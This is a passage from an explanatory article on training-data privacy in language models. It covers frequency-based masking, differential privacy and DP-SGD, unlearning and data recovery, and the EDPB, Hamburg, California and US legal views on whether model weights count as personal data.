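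### Training only on words that several people use

Boutet and colleagues propose a method based on how many patients' records contain each word. It applies to models like BERT, which learn by predicting masked words from the words around them. Before fine-tuning such a model on hospital records, the researchers list every word that appears in only one patient's records, along with the names and other direct identifiers found by a detection program. They never mask the listed words during fine-tuning, so the model is not trained to predict them. Every word it is trained to predict appears in the records of at least two patients, which the researchers compare to k-anonymity with k = 2. A hospital can choose a higher k.

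For the largest model, the new method cut the share of patients detected by the researchers' membership inference attack from 31% to 2.3%. The model did as well as ordinarily fine-tuned models at two later tasks, identifying patients' smoking status and obesity-related conditions. But the attack relies on the model predicting patients' unique words, which the method trains it not to do, so an attack that looked for something else might detect more patients.

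The method guarantees only that the model never had to predict a listed word during fine-tuning. Boutet and colleagues describe it as a practical step without formal guarantees. It is weaker than k-anonymity because the list covers single words rather than combinations of values. Mara shares each of three details (her occupation, birth year and district) with other members, so none would be on the list, although together they fit only her. The researchers also tried listing short sequences of words that only one patient used, but that would not catch three facts in separate sentences.

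Listed words also stay in the surrounding text. If a second forum member writes about migraines, "migraine" comes off the list, and the model can then be trained to predict it in a sentence that contains Mara's name. It might learn to associate her with migraines without being trained to predict her name. The researchers consider the risk of leaving identifiers in the context small, but their main privacy measure checks whether the model predicts identifiers, so it would miss this kind of disclosure.

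Forum members also write about one another, which raises a further difficulty. If Mara's cousin joins and also posts Mara's number, the number appears in two members' text and passes the test for k = 2, though it belongs to only one person. The program that detects direct identifiers would then have to catch it.

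## Differential privacy and removal after training

A file of weights has no matching records to count, but a developer can limit how much any one record affects the file. Differential privacy is a limit of this kind, and it applies to the training algorithm. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ by one unit of data, such as a single forum post. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

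Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

Here M is the whole training procedure, and its output is the finished weights. E could be the set of weights that make a model complete Mara's phone number. With ε = 2 and δ = 0, adding one post that contains her number makes training at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely to produce such weights. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit.

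The definition compares the algorithm's behavior on two training sets, so it applies to any output, including one without rows or columns. Prompting a model, fine-tuning it on other data or inspecting its weights cannot raise ε, because each is a further computation on M's output. Combining releases weakens the protection, but by a known amount. If two hospitals each publish a model with ε = 2, the pair satisfies ε = 4 for a patient with one record in each. By contrast, combining two k-anonymous tables can reveal such a patient's diagnosis outright.

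### Clipping, noise and accounting

Developers usually achieve differential privacy with DP-SGD, a private version of the ordinary training procedure. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each batch of examples. The gradient has one number per weight, giving the direction and size of the change that would improve the model's predictions.

DP-SGD computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example and clips it to a maximum length C:

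ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.4 stays the same. However badly the model predicts Mara's number, the limit caps how much her post can change the weights.

The program then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by the batch size B:

update = (1/B) · (Σᵢ ḡᵢ + noise)

The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σC for each weight. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on its 1-billion-weight model of the same name, gives a σ of about 0.61 and an average batch of about 518,000 text sequences. If 1% of those sequences contribute at full strength in the same direction, their contributions add up to about 5,180C, compared with at most C from a single sequence and typical noise of about 0.61C in that direction. The noise therefore has little effect on common patterns.

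That is still more than the typical noise, so a single step could reveal a sequence if an attacker knew which step to examine. Random batches make this much harder. VaultGemma's training data held 13 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024, so each sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch and would appear in about four batches over 100,000 steps.

Finally, an accounting program calculates the total privacy loss from the noise level σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps. Developers often choose ε first, then find the noise level that achieves it. VaultGemma's total was ε ≤ 2, with δ at about one in nine billion.

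### One bound for three kinds of attack

An ε of 2 does not directly tell Mara how likely a stranger is to get her number. Kulynych and colleagues convert it into a limit on an attacker's success. They start with the best possible membership inference attack. Let f(α) be the lowest rate at which it can miss a record that was in the training data, if it wrongly flags absent records at rate α. For an algorithm known only to be (ε, δ)-differentially private,

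f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α)}.

Their result is that

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

The same formula covers singling out, attribute inference and reconstruction, with a different baseline for each. For singling out, the baseline is the chance that the attacker's description fits a random candidate. For attribute inference, it is the chance that the best blind guess is right. For reconstruction, it is the chance that such a guess comes close enough to the whole record.

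The reasoning is short. If training had left out the only post with Mara's number, the weights would contain no information about her digits, and an attack would succeed at the baseline rate b. Putting the post back can multiply that rate by at most e^ε. It can also shrink the attacker's failure rate, 1 − b, by at most the same factor. Ignoring δ,

success ≤ min{1, e^ε·b, 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − b)}.

For the last four digits of Mara's number, b is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the developer trains with ε = 2 per document. If the number appears in several documents, one can imagine removing them one at a time. Each removal changes the probability by a factor of at most e², so the values of ε add up:

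| Posts containing the number | Total ε | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.074% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.55% |
| 3 | 6 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 8 | 30% |
| 5 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

Mara has posted her number three times, so an attacker who gets one guess succeeds at most 4% of the time. In the earlier example of ordinary training, the model gave the right ending a probability of about 66%. If she had posted it five times, the guarantee would give her no useful protection.

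The bound depends on the choice of baseline. An attacker who has narrowed the ending down to 100 possibilities has a baseline of 1%, and a single post then allows a success rate of up to 7.4%. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a publisher could make a release look safe by assuming an attacker who knows too little.

Judging every release by its worst case is the opposite mistake. The table also overstates the risk because a single pair of ε and δ is a crude summary of an algorithm. Computing f for the algorithm itself gives a tighter limit. Kulynych and colleagues did this for state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has an ε of 10.6. They limited an attacker's gain over the baseline to 52 percentage points at the baseline most favourable to the attacker and less at others, compared with more than 99 points under a standard analysis.

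For a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, they report a gain of less than 0.001 percentage points. That figure looks too low, because with normally distributed noise and the same 52-point worst case, their formula gives a success rate of about 1%, a gain of about one point. A 1% limit is still meaningful, whereas the last row of Mara's table has the same baseline and a similar ε but gives no protection.

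Tighter bounds also let developers add less noise for the same maximum risk. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of short texts, this reduction in noise raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

### The privacy unit

Each of Mara's posts counts separately in the table because the privacy unit is a document. The posts all disclose the same number, but a document-level guarantee protects that number less each time she repeats it. Such guarantees are therefore weak for people who post the same personal information many times, such as a phone number in every advertisement.

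VaultGemma's privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which can hold several short documents or part of a long one. Its developers included some documents in the training mixture up to seven times, though they included those from most sources fewer than three times. They counted each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate unit. If a page with Mara's number appeared seven times, the total ε would be 14, and the simple formula would give no useful limit for her last four digits.

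A forum's operator could instead use the account as the unit, by clipping the combined gradient of everything one member wrote. Mara's three posts would then count once, and the limit would fall back to 0.074%. But if her cousin also posted the number, it would appear in two units, and the limit would be 0.55%. On the open web, developers usually can't tell which documents concern the same person, so Kulynych and colleagues consider a document the more practical unit there. In the experiment where about 3% of personal details still leaked, Lukas and colleagues used an even smaller unit, the sentence.

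### What private pretraining costs

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest open-weight model trained from scratch with differential privacy. To test for memorisation, its developers prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million passages in its training data. None of these prompts led it to reproduce the next 50 tokens, even approximately. Every Gemma model they tested that was trained without differential privacy had memorised some passages.

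The model is also much less capable. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had it write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. The table combines their results with the developers' own. All figures are percentages:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
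|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Correct claims in articles about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 is a newer design. But Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma and has about twice as many weights, got 50.3% of its claims in the science articles right. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma on these articles, even though they date from after its training ended.

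Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this happens because noise spreads the model's probabilities over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. As a result, a private model often writes something false in place of what it failed to learn. If the same is true of contact details, a private model would rarely disclose Mara's number but might give a stranger's instead.

The same researchers measured how often a fact must appear before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts about capital cities, making 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. The test used only five facts at each frequency, and the larger batches of a model like VaultGemma would make the noise matter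 less. Still, the test illustrates a basic difficulty with DP-SGD, which cannot distinguish a private phone number from a harmless fact that few documents mention.

### Private fine-tuning and cheaper substitutes

Developers can save money by using DP-SGD just to fine-tune an ordinary model, but this protects only the fine-tuning data. If the original model had already memorised Mara's number from the web, private fine-tuning would not erase it, as *VaultGemma* points out.

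Differential privacy still reduces accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were new to it. On AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics, though it kept what it already knew from pretraining. In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) found that private fine-tuning with ε = 8 raised the smallest GPT-2 model's perplexity on court cases from 10.3 to 18.3.

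Private fine-tuning can protect people better than its formal guarantee implies. Zhao and colleagues planted invented drug names in patient records and repeated some of the records 64 times. With ε = 8 per record, 64 copies have a total ε of 512, which is too high to guarantee any protection. The privately trained models still showed little sign of having memorised the names, though a different attack might have found more.

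In the same study, private training reduced the models' ability to predict new medical records more than most of the alternatives did. Software that removed names and addresses before training gave little protection, because it left in details such as drug names, which are not identifiers. Having a language model rewrite each record and replace its rare details with plausible fictional ones gave the best balance between privacy and prediction. This method has no formal privacy guarantee, and it requires running every record through another model.

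Masking repeated details requires even fewer resources. In *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, Joshi and Smith (2025) used 10,000 Enron emails in which one address appeared 879 times. They kept the first occurrence of each address and replaced the others with invented addresses of the same form. Extraction fell by 80.81% on average, while perplexity rose by 5.73%. Deleting the email headers that contained repeated addresses, a form of deduplication, cut extraction by 69.38% and raised perplexity by 23.85%. But masking has to happen before training, so it cannot help someone whose details a model has already memorised.

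### Editing a trained model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining from scratch without the data achieves this but takes a lot of compute. Other methods take less because they adjust the existing weights or block particular answers.

Hughes and colleagues tried to find the parts of a model that produce personal details. They compared its behaviour on sentences from court cases and on copies with a name, location or nationality swapped. This let them score the connections between the model's components by how much they affected the prediction of the original detail. They selected connections that ranked in the top 5% or 1% for all three types of detail, then set them to zero or to an average value.

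For the medium-sized GPT-2, the share of personal details that appeared in its output fell from 8.5% to 1.2%, while perplexity rose only from about 9 to 10. The paper's results section reports reductions of 80–86% across the models, although its abstract gives the largest reduction as 65%. Combining the edit with private fine-tuning brought the share as low as 0.01% but reduced quality more.

In the largest GPT-2 model, the combined method left only about 1% of the details in the output, but around 80% of the details that did appear were real, so an attacker could trust them more.

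The researchers also tested the edit only on text that each model generated from an empty prompt, so prefix recall could still extract a detail like Mara's number.

### Removing one person's details can expose another's

Even full retraining can have side effects. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned models on text containing many email addresses, each appearing exactly once. They saved copies during training and prompted each with 25,000 short passages from the web.

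Some email addresses in the training data became extractable only later, after the model had trained on other text. The researchers call this assisted memorisation, and in their experiments it accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses. The cause was usually similar names in the later text. When the researchers repeated the later stage of training without text that contained matching names, all but 10 of 177 addresses memorised in this way were no longer extractable. If a model's original training data includes the email address of someone called Mara, fine-tuning on the emails of other people called Mara might therefore expose it.

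Adding some people's personal details to the training data also increased the extraction of other people's details by a factor of up to about 7.5. When the researchers removed some addresses and retrained the model, the new model memorised others that the old one had not. If another forum member asks the operator to delete their posts and the operator retrains the model, that member is safer, but the new model may now give out Mara's address.

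Differential privacy limits this effect too. If E in the definition is the event that a model outputs Mara's address, removing a different person's record can make E at most e^ε times as likely, apart from δ. If the operator removes many records at once, the limit weakens just as it does for repeated posts.

### Recovering what a model was supposed to forget

An unlearned model may pass the usual tests and still disclose the information it was meant to forget. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft trained a model with 3 billion weights on information about 200 fictitious authors, then used four unlearning methods to make it forget two of them. Three of the methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on the standard measure, which statistically compares the model with one that never saw the information.

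The researchers then had a second language model write questions about the two authors and revise those that failed. They used 40 facts and eight styles of question. The unlearned models revealed the target information in 72.8% to 84.3% of tests, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) publicized the results on November 30.

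These rates probably overstate how much the models remembered. An automated judge decided whether an answer revealed the information, and it counted even a small overlap with the correct answer as a success. One of the researchers checked ten answers by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a false answer as a leak. Some answers, such as an author's gender, were also easy to guess, and the study gives no baseline success rate for a model that never learned about these authors.

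Questions in seven other languages recovered the information in 2.95% of tests. But the two rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers scored these answers by word overlap with a reference answer and did not check that measure against human judgement.

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then used several unlearning methods to try to remove some of these details. After one method, the model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, yet an auditor with access to its weights could recover up to 97% of the postcodes it was meant to forget. Blind guesses would almost never be right, because the six-character format they used allows over 17 million combinations.

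The method failed because it trained the model to avoid the correct answer. A model that has never seen Mara's number gives each correct digit a probability of about 1/10. If unlearning pushes that probability far below 1/10, the digit stands out again because the model avoids it. To erase the number, unlearning would have to make the model give each digit the probability it would have given if it had not been trained on her posts.

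Traces of this kind are common. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined 398 publicly available unlearned models and found that most retained far more internal access to the target information than models that had never learned it. The more access a model retained, the faster it relearned the information in later training. Training a model to lower its access score reduced the score, but the model recovered more of the information afterwards than it would have without that training.

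Newer methods leave less to recover. In tests with reworded questions, longer conversations and other attacks, *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports worst-case recovery of 27.8% to 38.4% for its own method, against 39.6% to 53.6% for an older one. When retrained on the forgotten material, its model took 820 steps to regain 90% of its original recall, compared with 290 for the older method. This is a clear improvement, but personal data such as phone numbers may still be recoverable from the model.

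A model may also infer a deleted fact from others it retains, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found. If a developer removes Mara's home district but leaves the name and location of her clinic, the model can still produce a reasonable guess at the district.

One way to avoid editing weights is to store facts in a database that the model consults. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested 12,228 deletions from thirteen such databases. When the system still gave the right answer after a deletion, it had nearly always found the fact in a similar entry rather than in its weights. The person who runs the database can therefore remove Mara's number by deleting its entry, provided they also find and delete the entry based on her cousin's post.

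### Copies that nobody can recall

Removing information from a model, like withdrawing a published dataset, does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. When Harvard and MIT replaced the EdX data, anyone who had the original could keep it. If a developer edits an open model to remove Mara's number, people with the earlier weights can still extract it. Having both versions may even help an attacker, who can compare them to look for what changed.

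A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can also withdraw the old model and block answers that contain Mara's number, even if the number remains in the weights. That protection lasts only while the company controls the weights, because a stolen or published copy would not include the block.

Differential privacy takes effect during training, so it applies to every copy of the model. But developers cannot strengthen it for weights they have already released. If a developer decides that an ε of 10 was too high and trains a new model with an ε of 2, people who downloaded the first model still have one with an ε of 10.

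## When European and US law treats a model as personal data

A developer who can't withdraw published weights may still have legal duties to the people in the training data. In the EU, those duties depend partly on whether the weights count as personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If they do, a company needs a legal basis to keep a copy, and Mara can ask it to erase her number. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR does not cover them, but it still covers the training posts and anything a chatbot writes about her.

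### From datasets to models

European regulators first wrote their anonymity tests for datasets. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), said that a dataset could count as anonymous if nobody could single out a person in it, link records about the same person, or infer information about someone. If a dataset failed any of these three criteria, its publisher had to evaluate the risk of identification thoroughly. The forum's original table fails all three, because an attacker can single out Mara in row 4, link that row to the choir's list, and then infer her treatment.

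In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that a finished model trained on personal data can itself count as personal data. Ireland's data protection authority had raised the question in September 2024. The board reasoned that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that encoded information can still relate to a person even if revealing the connection requires software.

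Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody will extract personal data about anyone in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Some models can never qualify as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

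The EDPB acknowledged that models usually contain no records to isolate or link, which is also why k-anonymity cannot be measured on a file of weights. But it did not conclude from this that models meet the 2014 criteria, and it expects most to need a thorough evaluation because attackers may still extract or infer information from them.

The developer has to supply the evidence. A regulator can look at how the developer chose and filtered the training text, whether it used differential privacy, and how it tested the model. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks that the test covered. Output filters can make it harder to obtain personal data through queries, but they don't protect against someone who has the weights. If the documentation does not show that the developer took effective measures, the regulator can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rules without extracting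 any personal data itself.

### Hamburg's case that weights store no personal data

Five months earlier, the data protection authority (DPA) of the German state of Hamburg had taken the opposite view. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data, so merely keeping one does not count as processing under the GDPR.

One of the authority's arguments is that tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text, contain no information about anybody. The name "Mia Müller" enters a model as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and on this argument the weights capture only how these fragments relate to one another. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but the authority argues that these have a targeted link to a person or their property that tokens and weights lack.

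This argument is too broad because it would also apply to a tokenised copy of Mara's post, which consists of fragments but which software could turn back into her phone number without any loss. The answer should depend on whether the weights preserve the order of the fragments. If a model gives one ending out of 10,000 a probability of 0.66, it has retained something about Mara's number and not just a general pattern of language. The authority rejects a comparison with encryption because no key can restore all the training data. That is true, but a stranger needs only the part with Mara's number to call her.

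The Hamburg DPA also argues that extraction takes too much effort. Under EU case law, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or requires disproportionate time, cost and labour. Extraction attacks require expertise, and checking the results requires training data that developers rarely publish. Bypassing a developer's safeguards may also be illegal in Germany.

The experiments partly support this. Luo and colleagues found that many apparently memorised details were probably guesses, and they needed the training corpus to investigate. The authority describes extraction mainly as a problem of fine-tuned models under targeted attack, but Subramani and colleagues obtained exact email addresses from ordinary pretrained models by supplying the words that came before them in the training data. Someone who has those words needs little expertise to do the same.

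If Hamburg is right, Mara can demand the correction or deletion of a chatbot's output about her, but not a change to the weights. A company could also lawfully use a model that another company had trained unlawfully. The EDPB agrees on this second point only when the model is demonstrably anonymous. If personal data remain in the weights, regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of later use. When another company deploys the model, regulators should consider whether that company properly checked that the developer had not trained it unlawfully.

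Other authorities and lawyers have disagreed on this question. In 2023, Denmark's data protection agency compared a model to a statistical report and concluded that the model contains no personal data. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) treats the prompt as the means of identification, so in its view the answer depends on how likely someone is to enter the right prompt in a particular application.

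### The three criteria in the 2026 draft

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July 2026, revise the 2014 criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no combination of attribute values that is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect a record to other data about the same person.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a "specific and meaningful" inference.

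An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. To also be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and it must rely on the data in question rather than on general knowledge or facts about the population. Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, though further analysis may show that data failing one are anonymous too.

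The No Record Isolation criterion appears stricter than k-anonymity because it refers to attributes in general, not just quasi-identifiers. On a literal reading, the forum's 3-anonymous table fails it. Mara's row is the only one that combines district 402 with migraine treatment, and four of the six rows are unique in this way. The table could still count as anonymous if nobody likely to obtain it could tell which row was hers.

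The EDPB groups AI models with aggregate data, which describe groups of people and contain no individual records. The criteria on isolation and linkage mainly concern records, so the main criterion for a model is No Inference. Under paragraph 82, if someone prompts a model with outside facts to elicit new information about a particular person, that is a specific inference, and the model fails the criterion if the inference is also meaningful.

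The EDPB places this paragraph under the heading "Inferred linkage to additional information", so it sees a similarity between prompting a model and linking a table, which gives the explanatory claim some support. But the classification depends on what the attacker learns, so it would be the same whether extra facts in the prompt worked like a lookup key or just helped the model continue a memorised passage.

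### Testing for Mara's number

The EDPB would ideally decide whether an inference relies on a person's data by tracing how the inference arises. That is difficult with billions of weights, so the draft offers a comparison, which footnote 43 sets out formally. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without anything relating to the person, and A the process that produces the release, which for a model means training. If an inference about the person works equally well from A(D) and A(D′), it comes from information about the population and not from the person's data.

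This is nearly the same test as counterfactual memorisation, except that D′ leaves out everything about the person and not just one document.

Mara's phone number fails the test, since a model trained without her posts would almost never produce it. The inference therefore relies on her data, and it affects her interests because it lets strangers call her. For her work email, which a model can mostly guess, the gap in probability was only 0.05. The draft refers to a significant difference but gives no threshold, so it is unclear whether a gap this small would count.

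When a developer cannot trace an inference or make the comparison, the EDPB lets the developer argue that the answer could have come from general knowledge. That argument would work for an address that follows a known convention, but not for a phone number whose digits follow no rule.

Another approach is differential privacy, which limits in advance how much A(D) and A(D′) can differ. In the earlier example with three posts, an attacker would get the last four digits of Mara's number at most 4% of the time. The legal test is whether the likelihood of identification is "insignificant", but the EDPB has not given a figure, so a regulator would have to decide whether 4% is low enough.

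#### One success is enough

Under paragraph 87, a technique can count as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. The EDPB also treats a mixed dataset as personal data unless its holder handles the anonymous and personal parts separately. Nobody can separate Mara's number from the rest of the weights, so if a stranger can extract it, the whole file is likely to count as personal data.

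A low average extraction rate is therefore a weak defence. The largest model in Luo and colleagues' study completed only 0.23% of phone numbers, and many of those were easy to guess from the prompt. But a single number that the model had memorised rather than guessed could be enough to make the file personal data.

#### The attacker must recognise the answer

The attacker must also have enough confidence in the result to treat the person differently from others. In Example 20 of the draft, an attacker uses data about a large organisation's employees to infer their salaries. The method works for one employee, but the attacker can only guess which one. The EDPB concludes that this does not violate No Inference. By the same reasoning, predicate singling out might not count by itself, because the attacker does not learn whether it worked.

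Suppose a stranger asks a model for the phone numbers of 100 local people and gets 100 plausible answers, of which only Mara's is right. If the stranger cannot tell which answer is right, each has a 1% chance, and Example 20 suggests that the model passes.

The result changes if the stranger can recognise Mara's number. Anyone with the weights can read the model's probabilities, and an ending with a probability of 0.66 would stand out if the others were near 0.0001. The stranger could also call all 100 numbers. The EDPB defines means of identification broadly enough to include a web search, so phone calls would probably count too.

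Example 20 may therefore excuse more leaks of medical facts than of contact details, because medical facts are harder to check. A model could reveal Mara's migraine treatment among many false claims about other people and still pass the test. The test makes sense for deciding whether the data identify her, but it would not protect her from an employer who believed the claim without checking it.

### The same weights in different hands

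The 2026 draft follows a September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority for failing banks, had sent comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court ruled that such data can be personal for a holder who can identify the people and anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to do so. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that anonymity depends on who has the data and what they can do with it.

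The SRB still had to tell people at the time of collection who would receive their comments, because the data were personal data for the SRB itself. A sender therefore keeps its duties to the people it collected data from, even if the recipient cannot identify them.

The ruling could help a hospital that trains a model on its patients' records and gives the weights to an independent research institute. The hospital has the original records, so it can use them to choose prompts and check the model's answers. If the institute has neither the records nor another way to identify patients, and keeps the model secure, the same weights could be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for the institute.

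Publishing the weights largely removes this advantage. As the EDPB reads the case law, data are personal for the purposes of a transfer if the holder is reasonably likely to pass them on and one cannot rule out that the recipient has realistic means of identifying someone. The data then also become indirectly personal for the sender. Anyone may be able to get public data, including a former colleague who remembers how Mara's post began or someone who saved the forum before she deleted her post. A developer who publishes weights therefore cannot rely on its own inability to extract her number.

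The EDPB warns developers against assuming that nobody will want to identify people from a model, because motives are hard to assess and can change. It also expects AI agents to make identification faster and cheaper, which weakens Hamburg's argument about effort. If identification becomes likely enough, anonymous data become personal again. The EDPB recommends checking for this periodically, but a developer who has released open weights may find that the data are now personal after thousands of people have downloaded the file.

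A company that keeps its weights on its own servers has a better case that its model is not personal data, because outsiders can only send queries. It still has to consider leaks and theft. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, but not where there is evidence of a concrete risk, such as poor security or earlier break-ins.

The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB does not appear to have published a final version by early December, so the draft's examples and the wording of its criteria may still change. The final version is meant to replace the 2014 opinion.

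### The proposal to change the definition

The EU may also amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that one amendment would have established that data that could be used to identify someone are not necessarily personal. The EDPB opposed it, as did the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions and whose head warned that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

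The member states have rejected that amendment. Their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October, keeps the existing definition. But Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the position would make it easier to train AI on personal data. Companies with a "legitimate interest" could do so without replacing identifiers, and people would have a right to object. Mara's posts might then enter training data more easily, while the legal test for the finished weights would stay the same.

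The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council will follow. On 19 November, LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a statement the French human rights group signed with other organisations, urged lawmakers not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification.

### California's AB 1008

In September 2024, California's governor signed AB 1008, which amended the California Consumer Privacy Act. Francis, Do and Gray explain in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that the amended act says personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The change took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*.

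An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, named the weights of neural networks instead. The difference matters because a system can include more than its weights. A chatbot that searches the web could give out Mara's number even if the developer never trained the model on her posts. Conversely, a filter might make a chatbot incapable of giving out a number that its weights contain. Unlike the EDPB's with-and-without test, the quoted wording also does not distinguish memorised details from correct guesses.

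In a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), an industry coalition asked the governor to veto the bill. The coalition called the wording inaccurate and misleading and objected that the bill did not define AI systems. The second objection is reasonable, because the examples above depend on where the system begins and ends.

Californian law may also not cover some of the text that models train on. A memo from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2024), notes that "publicly available information", as the act defines it, is not personal information. If Mara's forum posts met that definition, the act would not protect the number in them, whatever format it was in. Under one draft of AB 1008, information gathered by mass automated scraping would not have counted as "publicly available".

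### The argument for regulating outputs

In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, written for the International Center for Law and Economics, Stout (2026) argues that memorisation alone does not mean a model violates US privacy law. He contends that models hold statistical relationships rather than retrievable records, that they rarely memorise personal information, and that the risk arises mainly when someone obtains or uses an output.

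Stout's survey of federal law supports this. The main health privacy statute, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their business partners. Other statutes cover credit reporting, children's online services, financial institutions and video services. Each regulates how particular organisations collect, use or disclose identifiable information. A developer that trains a general-purpose model on web text usually falls outside all of them. The Federal Trade Commission has broader powers against unfair practices, but it must show a substantial injury, and Stout argues that a model's weights cause none until the model produces an output.

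Stout is also right that a correct phone number in a chatbot's answer does not prove that the model memorised it. Treating every such answer as a leak from the training data would mean blaming some developers for information their models never retained.

His evidence that memorisation is rare is weaker. He divides the 604 memorised passages that Carlini and colleagues found by the 600,000 that GPT-2 generated, to get a rate of about 0.1%. But the researchers inspected only 1,800 of the 600,000, so 0.1% is a minimum. About a third of those they inspected contained memorised text, but that figure is too high for the whole output because they had picked the ones most likely to contain it.

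Stout also describes phone numbers as predictable strings that models reproduce easily. Their format is predictable, but the digits of a particular number usually are not, and Subramani and colleagues found that models completed phone numbers much less often than email addresses. This finding supports his claim that such leaks are rare but undermines his explanation of which details are most at risk.

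In Europe, a model with a low extraction rate could still be treated as personal data, because extracting one person's data can be enough and merely storing personal data counts as processing. California law refers to systems "capable of outputting" personal information, which also seems to cover systems that have not yet disclosed any.

Regulating outputs makes the most sense when one company runs the model, since it can filter answers and respond to complaints. When the weights are open, the developer does not control what other people's copies produce. A stranger who extracts Mara's number from a copy at home is unlikely to be a hospital, a bank or a credit agency, so most of the federal statutes that Stout describes would not apply to them.
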